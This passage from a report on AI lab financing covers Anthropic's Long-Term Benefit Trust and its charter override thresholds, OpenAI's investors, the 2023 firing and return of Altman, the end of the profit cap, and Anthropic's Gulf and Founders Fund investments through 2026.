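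The two venture firms took about as much of the risk as FTX had and seem to have wanted a return. Amazon and Google could also expect to recover some of their money as payment for computing, which made large investments easier for them. No safety-motivated investor without data centres could have matched that arrangement, however rich.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Spark's round closed, Anthropic changed its charter to create the investors' board seat and a special class of stock for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic had written an earlier version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its Series A documents in 2021, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company redesigned it in the meantime.

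Anthropic meant the Trust to solve a problem with public benefit corporations. Their directors may weigh the public interest against profit, but normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors who always put profit first have little to fear from the public. Anthropic therefore made the Trust a stockholder with the power to choose directors. It expected the Trust to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure managers had reasons to test a model for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to release it.

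Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, which ran several effective altruist projects

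Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), lawyers who helped design the trust for Anthropic, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. The lawyers add that trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but that the company may withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets.

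The Trust thus gave people close to effective altruism a possible way to control Anthropic just as their share of the funding was shrinking, though it did not simply represent them. Matheny left the Trust in December 2023 and Christiano left in April 2024, and the Trust took some time to replace them.

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. A comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes a passage of the charter that set the last step for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier. Anthropic raised money fast enough to move the date up to November 2024. Eight months before that was March 2024, when Amazon paid its $2.75 billion. The cloud companies' money therefore gave the Trust the right to elect a majority about two and a half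 years sooner.

The Trust had planned to use its right to elect directors for the first time in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce its first choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser had left the board by then, and the Trust was slow to fill the seat. By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. The Trust had the right to fill four of them, one of which was vacant.

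### Could stockholders overrule the Trust?

Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that this might make the Trust ineffective. Anthropic had not published the required majorities, and a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach them. Even if stockholders never used this power, trustees might avoid doing anything stockholders would dislike.

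AI Lab Watch later obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By separate groups, all of which must agree | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred |
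| By all voting stock together | 75% | 85% |

Neither calculation counts non-voting stock, so Amazon and Google could not overrule the Trust however large their non-voting stakes became. The first method also gave the Series A investors a separate vote. Tallinn and the other early backers owned a shrinking part of Anthropic, but as long as they kept most of the Series A shares, the founders and later investors could not use this method without them. The founders and later investors could still use the second method if they had enough votes.

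The first method also required the founders' agreement, and the founders probably held enough votes to make the second very difficult without their support. The thresholds therefore protected the Trust better against outside investors acting alone than against investors and founders acting together.

The charter also required 75% of the directors to approve such a change. On a board of five that meant four, so once the Trust had elected three directors, at least two of them would have to agree. This protection is strong but covers only changes to the charter. The Trust also operates under a separate agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026. loops found no way in the charter for stockholders to override the Trust by themselves and concluded that any such power must be in that agreement.

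Morley and his colleagues write that the company and some long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the agreement. AI Lab Watch at first feared that this was another way to control the trustees. A later comment on LessWrong reported an outside opinion that such a provision is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break their own rules.

When Anthropic announced the Trust, it defended the stockholders' power as a way to repair the arrangement if the trustees blocked a necessary change. It called the Trust an experiment and said that people rarely get something like this right the first time. The required majorities rise over time because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and thought the stakes would grow. This is a reasonable case for an override, and AI Lab Watch agreed that someone might need power over the Trust. Its main complaint was about secrecy, which Anthropic's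 explanation did not address. The public, whose interests the Trust was supposed to protect, could not ask to see the terms as an investor could before putting in money.

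## OpenAI, 2021 to 2026: venture funds, the board crisis and the end of the profit cap

OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the kind of power that Anthropic hoped its Trust would acquire. The board chose its own members, and investors had no vote. In November 2023 it used its power to fire Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. By then several venture funds had joined OpenAI's few investors from 2019, and partners at some of these funds were publicly arguing for faster AI development.

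### Venture funds buy from the staff

Most of these funds first bought OpenAI shares from its employees rather than from the company, through tender offers. In a tender offer, a company organises a sale of existing shares by many holders at one fixed price. A tender offer in 2021 valued OpenAI at about $14 billion, according to TenderOffer.co (2023). The buyers included Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Tiger Global and Bedrock Capital.

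The price had roughly doubled by April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Tiger Global, Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and K2 Global then bought shares at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, TechCrunch reported in an article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation*. One source told TechCrunch that Peter Thiel's Founders Fund was investing too. Together the funds paid just over $300 million for about 1% of OpenAI. TechCrunch later added that this was part of a tender offer, so the money went to the shareholders who sold.

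The funds got a claim on OpenAI's profits, still limited by the cap, but no say in who sat on the board. They had little bargaining power because OpenAI did not need their money. Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest about $10 billion, more than 30 times what the funds paid in April.

Semafor reported that month that Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that, up to a cap. Inshorts' *OpenAI raises $300 mn at $27 bn-$29 bn valuation*, which also repeats TechCrunch's reporting, says that outside investors owned over 30% of OpenAI after the April sale. The 49% and 30% figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. Microsoft later said it had held 32.5% before the most recent rounds, so most of what outsiders owned in 2023 was probably Microsoft's.

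### What the funds' partners said

Marc Andreessen published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 and his manifesto that October. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had bought OpenAI shares in 2021. The firm can be called accelerationist from 2023 based on these essays, but they don't show that the same beliefs led it to invest two years earlier.

The table classifies five of the funds by what their partners have said in public. It lists only purchases that the press reported, so some may be missing.

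| Fund | Reported purchases | Public statements | Kind of investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures | 2019, 2024 | Vinod Khosla wrote in November 2023 that effective altruism could delay AI's benefits | Accelerationist from 2023 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2021, 2023, 2025, 2026 | Andreessen's essays of 2023 | Accelerationist from 2023 |
| Founders Fund | 2023, 2025, 2026 | Thiel criticises people who want to slow technology down | Accelerationist, if Thiel speaks for the firm |
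| Sequoia Capital | 2021, 2023, 2025, 2026 | Partner David Cahn asked whether AI revenue could ever repay the spending on chips | Conventional |
| Thrive Capital | 2023, 2024, 2025 | No known position on the pace of AI | Conventional |

In April 2023 accelerationist and conventional funds bought OpenAI shares together, at about the same price. OpenAI could decide who took part in a tender offer, and there is no evidence that it preferred either kind of fund. Both kinds also had a simpler, commercial reason to buy, since ChatGPT had become one of the fastest-growing products ever released.

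### The board fires Altman

OpenAI's board removed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, as CJR recounted in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023). Four of the board's six members voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, after his wife helped found Anthropic. Reid Hoffman, the director with the closest ties to investors, had left in March 2023.

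Microsoft, which had invested billions, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The venture funds had no right to be consulted either. Reuters reported that some took legal advice on suing the directors. Their case looked weak because every investor had signed an agreement that put OpenAI's mission ahead of their returns.

Investors could still make the decision very costly for OpenAI's staff. Thrive, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures were about to lead another purchase of employee shares at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Nover, in *OpenAI moves forward with stock sale*. That was about three times the April price. The buyers had not yet paid and could refuse to go ahead under a new chief executive, which employees could see without anyone openly threatening them.

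Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company. In an open letter to the board, OpenAI employees wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them, and threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* (Carter, 2023) reports that some 700 of about 770 employees signed. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, was among them. A few signatories told reporters that their right to live in the United States depended on their jobs.

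Microsoft also controlled the computers OpenAI ran on. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a large part of the full investment was cloud computing, not cash. An OpenAI without Altman would therefore have depended on Microsoft to keep its models running and to deliver most of the promised investment. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them" and had the people, the computing and the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

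The directors had few alternatives. They approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Khosla posted that his firm wanted Altman back at OpenAI but would back him in whatever he did next. Investors had some power over OpenAI, even without a vote, because they could fund Altman elsewhere.

Altman returned on the night of November 21. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by the former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, as MacLellan (2023) reported in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*. Microsoft got a board observer. The share sale went ahead in early 2024.

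It is hard to say how much of this the investors caused. Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had given them almost no explanation for firing him. But the threat by 700 people to resign was much stronger because Microsoft had offered to hire them all and had enough computers for their work. That offer was probably the most important thing any investor did that week, and Microsoft could make it only because it was also OpenAI's supplier. The venture funds could offer or withdraw money, but they could not have taken on the lab's staff and work themselves.

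### The argument over effective altruism

Khosla made the most direct attack on the board's beliefs in an article for The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title, director of strategy at a Georgetown research centre, as the sort of credential that makes people wrongly think they understand how companies innovate. He called himself OpenAI's first venture investor in the same article.

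This is the accelerationist case applied to a single decision. But Khosla's anger could be explained just as easily by money as by his views on AI. His firm's 2019 stake of about 5%, if undiluted, would have been worth $4.3 billion at an $86 billion valuation. The conventional funds that were about to buy shares also wanted Altman back, and they gave no ideological reasons.

An opinion piece in Scientific American, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, agreed with Khosla about who had won, but thought it a disaster. It called the outcome a resounding victory for effective accelerationists and said that very rich people had forced out the whole board. That was an exaggeration, since D'Angelo kept his seat. Most of the rich people involved were also protecting an investment, and would have done so whatever they believed about technological progress.

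Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* doubted that the board had acted on ideology. A majority of directors had lost confidence in Altman, including Sutskever, who had worked with him for eight years and was not known as an effective altruist. The article contrasted the directors with the early Alameda Research employees who had tried to remove Sam Bankman-Fried before leaving in 2018 but lacked the power. OpenAI's directors had that power, at least on paper, but most of them lost their seats.

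At the time the directors said almost nothing in their own defence. A column reposted by techyes (2023) complained at the end of November that they had still given no evidence for their charge, and that conspiracy theories were spreading in the absence of an explanation. In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures, and that senior managers had privately accused him of lying. They concluded that a company's own rules cannot reliably withstand "the pressure of profit incentives".

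Toner gave examples in a podcast the same month. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said employees came to believe OpenAI would collapse unless Altman returned immediately. By her account, some feared this because they were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others because they loved their colleagues.

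The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, the old board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Toner and McCauley's account partly overlaps with these findings. They said they could not supervise a chief executive they did not believe, a concern that directors of any business could have, and did not claim to have fired him to slow AI down.

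### Money that OpenAI might have to repay

In 2019 OpenAI told investors not to count on getting anything back. After the board crisis, investors asked for much better terms. The table lists the company's main sales of new shares from then on, along with the larger sales of shares by employees. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) gives the figures for the first three sales of new shares.

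| Date | Who received the money | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| November 2024 | Employees | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion, in stages | $300 billion |
| October 2025 | Employees | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion, part of it conditional | $852 billion |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion |

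Thrive led the October 2024 round, investing more than $1 billion, and got an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation in 2025 if OpenAI met a revenue target. Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank, Khosla Ventures and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX joined the round, buying convertible notes. The investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure as a for-profit company and lift the cap on returns within two years.

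That clause gave the investors some of the influence they had lacked in 2023. They still could not vote for a director, but OpenAI would have struggled to return $6.6 billion that it had already spent on computing. The investors did not have to agree about AI for the clause to work, because all of them would earn more without a cap.

During the fundraising OpenAI also asked investors not to back five competitors, which Reuters identified as Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence, the search company Perplexity, and Glean, which sells search software to businesses. Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence to avoid commercial pressure, after leaving OpenAI earlier that year. Musk had signed the pause letter, but Perplexity and Glean had no position in the debate over AI risk. The five companies seem to have had only one thing in common, which is that they competed with OpenAI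 for customers, researchers or money.

Musk asked a court to forbid the request as an unlawful boycott, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied an injunction in March 2025. Altman has since denied under oath that OpenAI imposed a general ban. He said that investors with access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made more than passive investments in a competitor, and called this standard in the industry. Several of OpenAI's investors later bought shares in Anthropic.

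### SoftBank's conditions

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son, made a larger commitment than Thrive. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, supplying up to $30 billion itself and finding other investors for the rest. OpenAI would receive $10 billion at first and the remaining $30 billion around the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by December 31, the total would fall to $20 billion.

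With $20 billion at stake and a deadline nine months away, OpenAI had a stronger incentive to restructure than the two-year limit in Thrive's round had given it. Including the 2024 notes, it stood to lose up to $26.6 billion if it kept its old structure, about 200 times the total its donors had given between 2016 and 2020.

SoftBank also bought shares from OpenAI employees. It was the buyer in the November 2024 sale, which Barchart describes as OpenAI's earlier major tender offer. Fortune (2024) reported that Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark appeared to qualify to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned, which would have let SoftBank's money go to founders of Anthropic, a rival. In 2025 SoftBank bought another $1 billion of employees' shares at the $300 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025).

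In August 2025 the growth fund Dragoneer put $2.8 billion into an instalment of the $40 billion, and OpenAI came to make up about a tenth of Dragoneer's funds. Fortune (2025) reported that investors asked for five times the shares available, and that OpenAI gave some of its early backers less than they wanted to make room for new ones. The new investors were T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and TPG. Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Thrive also took part.

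This episode is more informative than OpenAI's earlier rounds because the company chose among willing investors. It favoured a large asset manager and two private equity firms over venture funds that had supported it for years, including two whose partners shared its optimism about AI. OpenAI had no obvious ideological reason for this preference, but a company preparing to list on the stock market would want such institutions as shareholders.

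By October 2025 OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a valuation of $500 billion. Barchart reports that the company authorised up to $10.3 billion of sales, but employees sold only $6.6 billion. Many evidently expected the price to keep rising. The buyers included Thrive, SoftBank and T. Rowe Price.

### The end of the profit cap

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit shares in the business but ended its control. Former employees and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control, but it still planned to remove the profit cap.

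OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Investors exchanged their claims on capped profits for ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

| Holder | Stake | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | $130 billion |
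| Employees and all other investors | about 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them. The two attorneys general also obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding safety and security questions. Investors therefore got the returns they had asked for but not control of the board. SoftBank was satisfied with this and paid its remaining $22.5 billion in December.

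Whether the Foundation got a good deal depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Under the cap, the nonprofit would have received everything after the first $250 billion or so. It now receives 26% from the first dollar. The table compares the two arrangements for the same totals, ignoring any later dilution.

| Total profits paid out | To the nonprofit under the cap | To the Foundation with a 26% stake |
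|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | nothing | $13 billion |
| $250 billion | nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

If *P* is the total in billions of dollars, the two arrangements pay the Foundation the same when *P* − 250 = 0.26*P*, or at about $338 billion. Above that total, the Foundation would have received more under the old cap than from its shares. Money raised after 2019 had probably pushed the investors' total limit above $250 billion, so the break-even total is likely to be higher. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that takes effect if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This would return part of what the Foundation gave up, but only if the company became worth trillions.

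The change was worst for the nonprofit in the case OpenAI's founders had designed the cap for, in which AGI earns more money than any company ever has. Investors who expected ordinary success gave up a fairly small part of their profits to the Foundation, while those who believed in AGI got rid of a limit they might have reached.

### Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in 2026

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). More investors joined before the round closed on March 31, bringing the total to $122 billion and the post-money valuation to $852 billion. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of the money. The roughly two dozen other investors included Andreessen Horowitz and MGX, and Microsoft invested again.

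Nvidia and Amazon both sell OpenAI the things it spends most on. The round came with commitments on Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips and a much larger partnership with Amazon's cloud business, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI raises $110 billion in largest-ever private tech funding round*. Amazon Web Services had been on OpenAI's list of donors in 2015. Eleven years later Amazon, which also owned a large part of Anthropic, invested hundreds of times more than all those donors had given, and could expect to get much of it back as revenue.

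Amazon has not yet paid most of the $50 billion it promised OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, which heise online's *Record Funding* identifies as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the 2019 deal with Microsoft, reaching AGI would instead have ended the investor's rights.

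The new shares made up 14.3% of the enlarged company. If OpenAI issues all of them, the Foundation's 26% stake falls to about 22%. The Foundation still appoints the directors, because that power does not depend on the size of its stake.

Andreessen Horowitz has never published the size of its stake in OpenAI, but the known rounds limit how large it could be. In April 2023 all the venture funds together bought about 1% of the company. In the $8.3 billion instalment of August 2025, investors other than Dragoneer bought at most 1.8%. In March 2026 investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank bought $12 billion of stock, or 1.4%. If Andreessen Horowitz had bought all of these shares, which it certainly did not, it would own a little over 4%. Its 2021 purchase could add something, but the most prominent accelerationist fund very probably owns less of OpenAI than the 5.9% Amazon has agreed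 to buy.

### The autumn round and the delayed listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the American securities regulator for a stock market listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman said that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and OpenAI sought private money instead. Its leaders thought the company was worth $1.5 trillion, while investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

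The company then sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion when some investors resisted. That was much closer to their first offer. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round with Coatue, an American technology fund. OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity in the Emirates, so the Gulf investors may become both shareholders and suppliers, much like the cloud companies.

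The first $11 billion arrived on November 6. Reuters reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) that SoftBank and MGX took part. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported in *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026) that Coatue and T. Rowe Price joined the first instalment, and that Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz were among the round's other investors. The accelerationist and conventional funds from the 2023 tender offer were thus still investing together, at more than 40 times the 2023 price.

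OpenAI has struggled to raise the rest of the money. It cut its target to $20 billion and gave investors more time. It had hoped to sell shares to rich individuals through investment banks, but one financial adviser told the Financial Times that not a single wealthy client was interested, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. Faisal (2026) relays this in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, and says that investors doubted the valuation and worried about how much cash the company needs. In these accounts, nobody refused because they thought OpenAI was too careful or too careless about AI.

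Their doubts have some basis. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. It has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at that rate, but by July it had also committed to spending more than $665 billion on chips and data centres, as Deutscher (2026) notes in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

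OpenAI now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Amazon can withhold its remaining $35 billion until OpenAI either goes public or builds AGI. That sum is more than three times what the autumn round has raised so far.

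## Anthropic, 2025 to 2026: Gulf funds, Founders Fund and the stock market

Anthropic went public in November 2026, before OpenAI. It had already raised $111.5 billion from private investors in four rounds over 15 months, nearly 160 times what it raised in its first two rounds. The table below lists the amounts, valuations and lead investors Anthropic announced for each round. The last column is the amount divided by the valuation.

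| Round | Announced | Amount | Post-money valuation | Lead investors | New shares as part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E | March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners | 5.7% |
| Series F | September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, with Fidelity and Lightspeed | 7.1% |
| Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue | 7.9% |
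| Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia | 6.7% |

An investor who neither bought nor sold shares kept 94.3% of their percentage stake after the first of these rounds and about 75% (0.943 × 0.929 × 0.921 × 0.933) after all four. A 1% stake held before the Series E would have shrunk to about 0.75% after the Series H, but its value would have risen from about $580 million after the Series E to $7.3 billion. Buying enough new shares to stay at 1% would have cost $1.1 billion. The actual fall in percentage was larger because Anthropic also issued shares to its staff and converted some investors' notes into stock.

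Some of the $111.5 billion came from earlier commitments. The Series H included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to Anthropic (2026). The Series G included part of an earlier commitment from Microsoft and Nvidia.

### The Gulf memo

Anthropic lost no money when it kept Saudi buyers away from FTX's shares in the company in 2024, but by July 2025 it wanted to raise money itself. Dario Amodei told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it", but he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow.

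His main reason was the amount of capital available in the Middle East, which he put at $100 billion or more. Benzinga quotes him as writing that without it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" that would give the investors no leverage over Anthropic. He accepted that the decision might look hypocritical.

The argument follows from the founders' belief that Anthropic has to stay close to the leading AI developers to do any good. Its weakness is that it could justify taking money from almost any investor, as long as the sums are large enough and the terms look harmless.

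The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that nobody can overpower them. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* objected more broadly that Anthropic's leaders had abandoned the company's founding ethical commitments. The first objection is more serious because it concerns a specific belief that Amodei still held. He could answer that a shareholder without votes or a board seat doesn't set the terms, so Gulf rulers would get richer without gaining any control over AI.

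That answer works only if the investors are passive in practice. Founders Fund had little formal control of DeepMind in 2012, but it mattered a great deal whether the firm would lead the next round. A fund able to invest tens of billions of dollars could gain similar influence over a lab that expected to need its money again, even if its contract gave it only a claim on profits.

Less than two months after the memo, Anthropic (2025) named Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, among the significant investors in its Series F. The Qatari fund invested again in the Series G, which Abu Dhabi's MGX helped lead. MGX also took part in the Series H. Anthropic has not said how much either fund invested.

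In hindsight, Anthropic probably did not need the Gulf funds. It raised $95 billion in the Series G and H, and the lead investors in both rounds were American except for GIC, which belongs to the government of Singapore. Unless the Gulf funds supplied a very large part of those rounds, Anthropic could probably have replaced them. Amodei could not have known this in July 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5 billion that August, roughly a tenth of what it reached by the following May.

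The memo is still unusually good evidence of how Anthropic weighed its principles against its need for money. Founders rarely admit in writing that they will seek money from investors they object to. Amodei also wrote it for his staff, many of whom were likely to dislike the decision, so he had less reason to exaggerate his enthusiasm than in a press release.

### Founders Fund, 1789 Capital and Andreessen Horowitz

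Peter Thiel's Founders Fund co-led the Series G with MGX, ICONIQ, Dragoneer and D. E. Shaw Ventures, alongside the two lead investors (Anthropic, 2026). It bought shares in Anthropic at a valuation of $380 billion, as did more than 30 other named investors. Founders Fund had backed DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anyone else would, and by one account stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream.

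The announcement includes statements from Coatue and GIC but none from Founders Fund, so the firm's reasons can only be inferred. Thiel criticises people who want to slow technology down, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a lab around caution. If that difference mattered to him, his firm could easily have backed only OpenAI, whose shares it already owned. The simplest explanation is that Founders Fund expected to make money.

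Anthropic had plenty of investors in February 2026 and could have left Founders Fund out, or let it buy shares without giving it a public role. It evidently did not think Thiel's opinions disqualified the fund, and it may even have wanted some backers with friends on the American right. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had struggled to deal with the second Trump administration, had put a former deputy chief of staff to President Trump on its board, and had explored taking money from a fund led by Donald Trump Jr.

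That fund was 1789 Capital, which favours companies that appeal to American conservatives. Press reports in February 2026 said it had decided on ideological grounds not to invest in Anthropic. If the reports are right, this is the clearest case in Anthropic's later history of an investor refusing the company because of its beliefs. Wei Dai had turned it down years earlier because he thought it would increase the risk of catastrophe. 1789's objection may have been as much about American party politics as about how fast AI should advance. The refusal did Anthropic no visible financial harm, since it raised $30 billion the same month.

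Andreessen Horowitz does not appear to have invested in Anthropic. None of the four announcements names it, but they list only lead and "significant" investors, so a small or indirect holding is possible, though a large one is unlikely. The two companies have also funded opposing political groups. Andreessen Horowitz is one of the main funders of Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports more regulation.

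Funds that already backed OpenAI had another reason to avoid Anthropic, because venture firms traditionally didn't invest in direct competitors. A firm learns each company's secrets and is supposed to help it win. Torrence and Mascarenhas (2026) describe in *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* how the size of these rounds weakened that custom, as both labs turned to the same investors. The table compares six of OpenAI's backers.

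| OpenAI investor | Kind | Named in Anthropic's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | Accelerationist, if Thiel speaks for the firm | Series G |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Accelerationist | None |
| Khosla Ventures | Accelerationist | None |
| Sequoia Capital | Conventional | Series G and H |
| Thrive Capital | Conventional | None |
| MGX | Sovereign fund | Series G and H |

Two of the three accelerationist firms are missing from Anthropic's investors, as one would expect if ideology mattered. Thrive, which has taken no public position on the pace of AI, is missing too. Thrive and Khosla Ventures had both made unusually large or early bets on OpenAI, so loyalty to that investment explains their absence at least as well as ideology does. Six investors are too few to distinguish the two explanations, but the table does rule out a strict division in which accelerationists funded one lab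 and everyone else funded the other.

OpenAI had asked investors in 2024 not to back Anthropic and four other companies, but the request had little lasting effect. Coatue, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price, Blackstone and TPG bought shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as did Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

### What the conventional funds gave as their reasons

Most of the investors who gave their reasons in Anthropic's announcements talked about customers and growth. Philippe Laffont of Coatue cited the company's work on coding and on systems for businesses. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter mentioned how widely people had adopted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Alfred Lin of Sequoia said that Claude was learning how companies operate. GIC's Choo Yong Cheen listed safety, along with performance and scale, among the things that would help Anthropic succeed over the long term.

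Divesh Makan of ICONIQ said his firm's decision to lead the Series F reflected "our belief in their values" and in the founders' ability to shape responsible AI. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks praised Anthropic's employees for believing they were doing the most important work of their lives, and said the company's mission and commercial success strengthened each other.

Anthropic chose these statements for its press releases, so they are a poor sample of what investors thought. They also don't show whether investors valued safety for its own sake or for profit. A bank or a drug company wants an AI system that behaves predictably, so an investor who cares only about sales has good reason to praise Anthropic's work on safety. No investor offered in these statements to accept a lower return for the sake of caution, which would have been evidence of a stronger commitment.

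Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* is more useful because it explains a departure from the firm's usual strategy of investing in very young companies. When Point Nine made the exception, it had heard rumours of a much more capable model, which Anthropic later announced as Mythos. The firm defends its bet on growth mainly by pointing to revenue, which passed an annual rate of $30 billion in early April 2026 and reportedly passed $40 billion a few weeks later, after Point Nine had decided to invest. It thinks revenue would have been higher still if Anthropic had owned more computing power.

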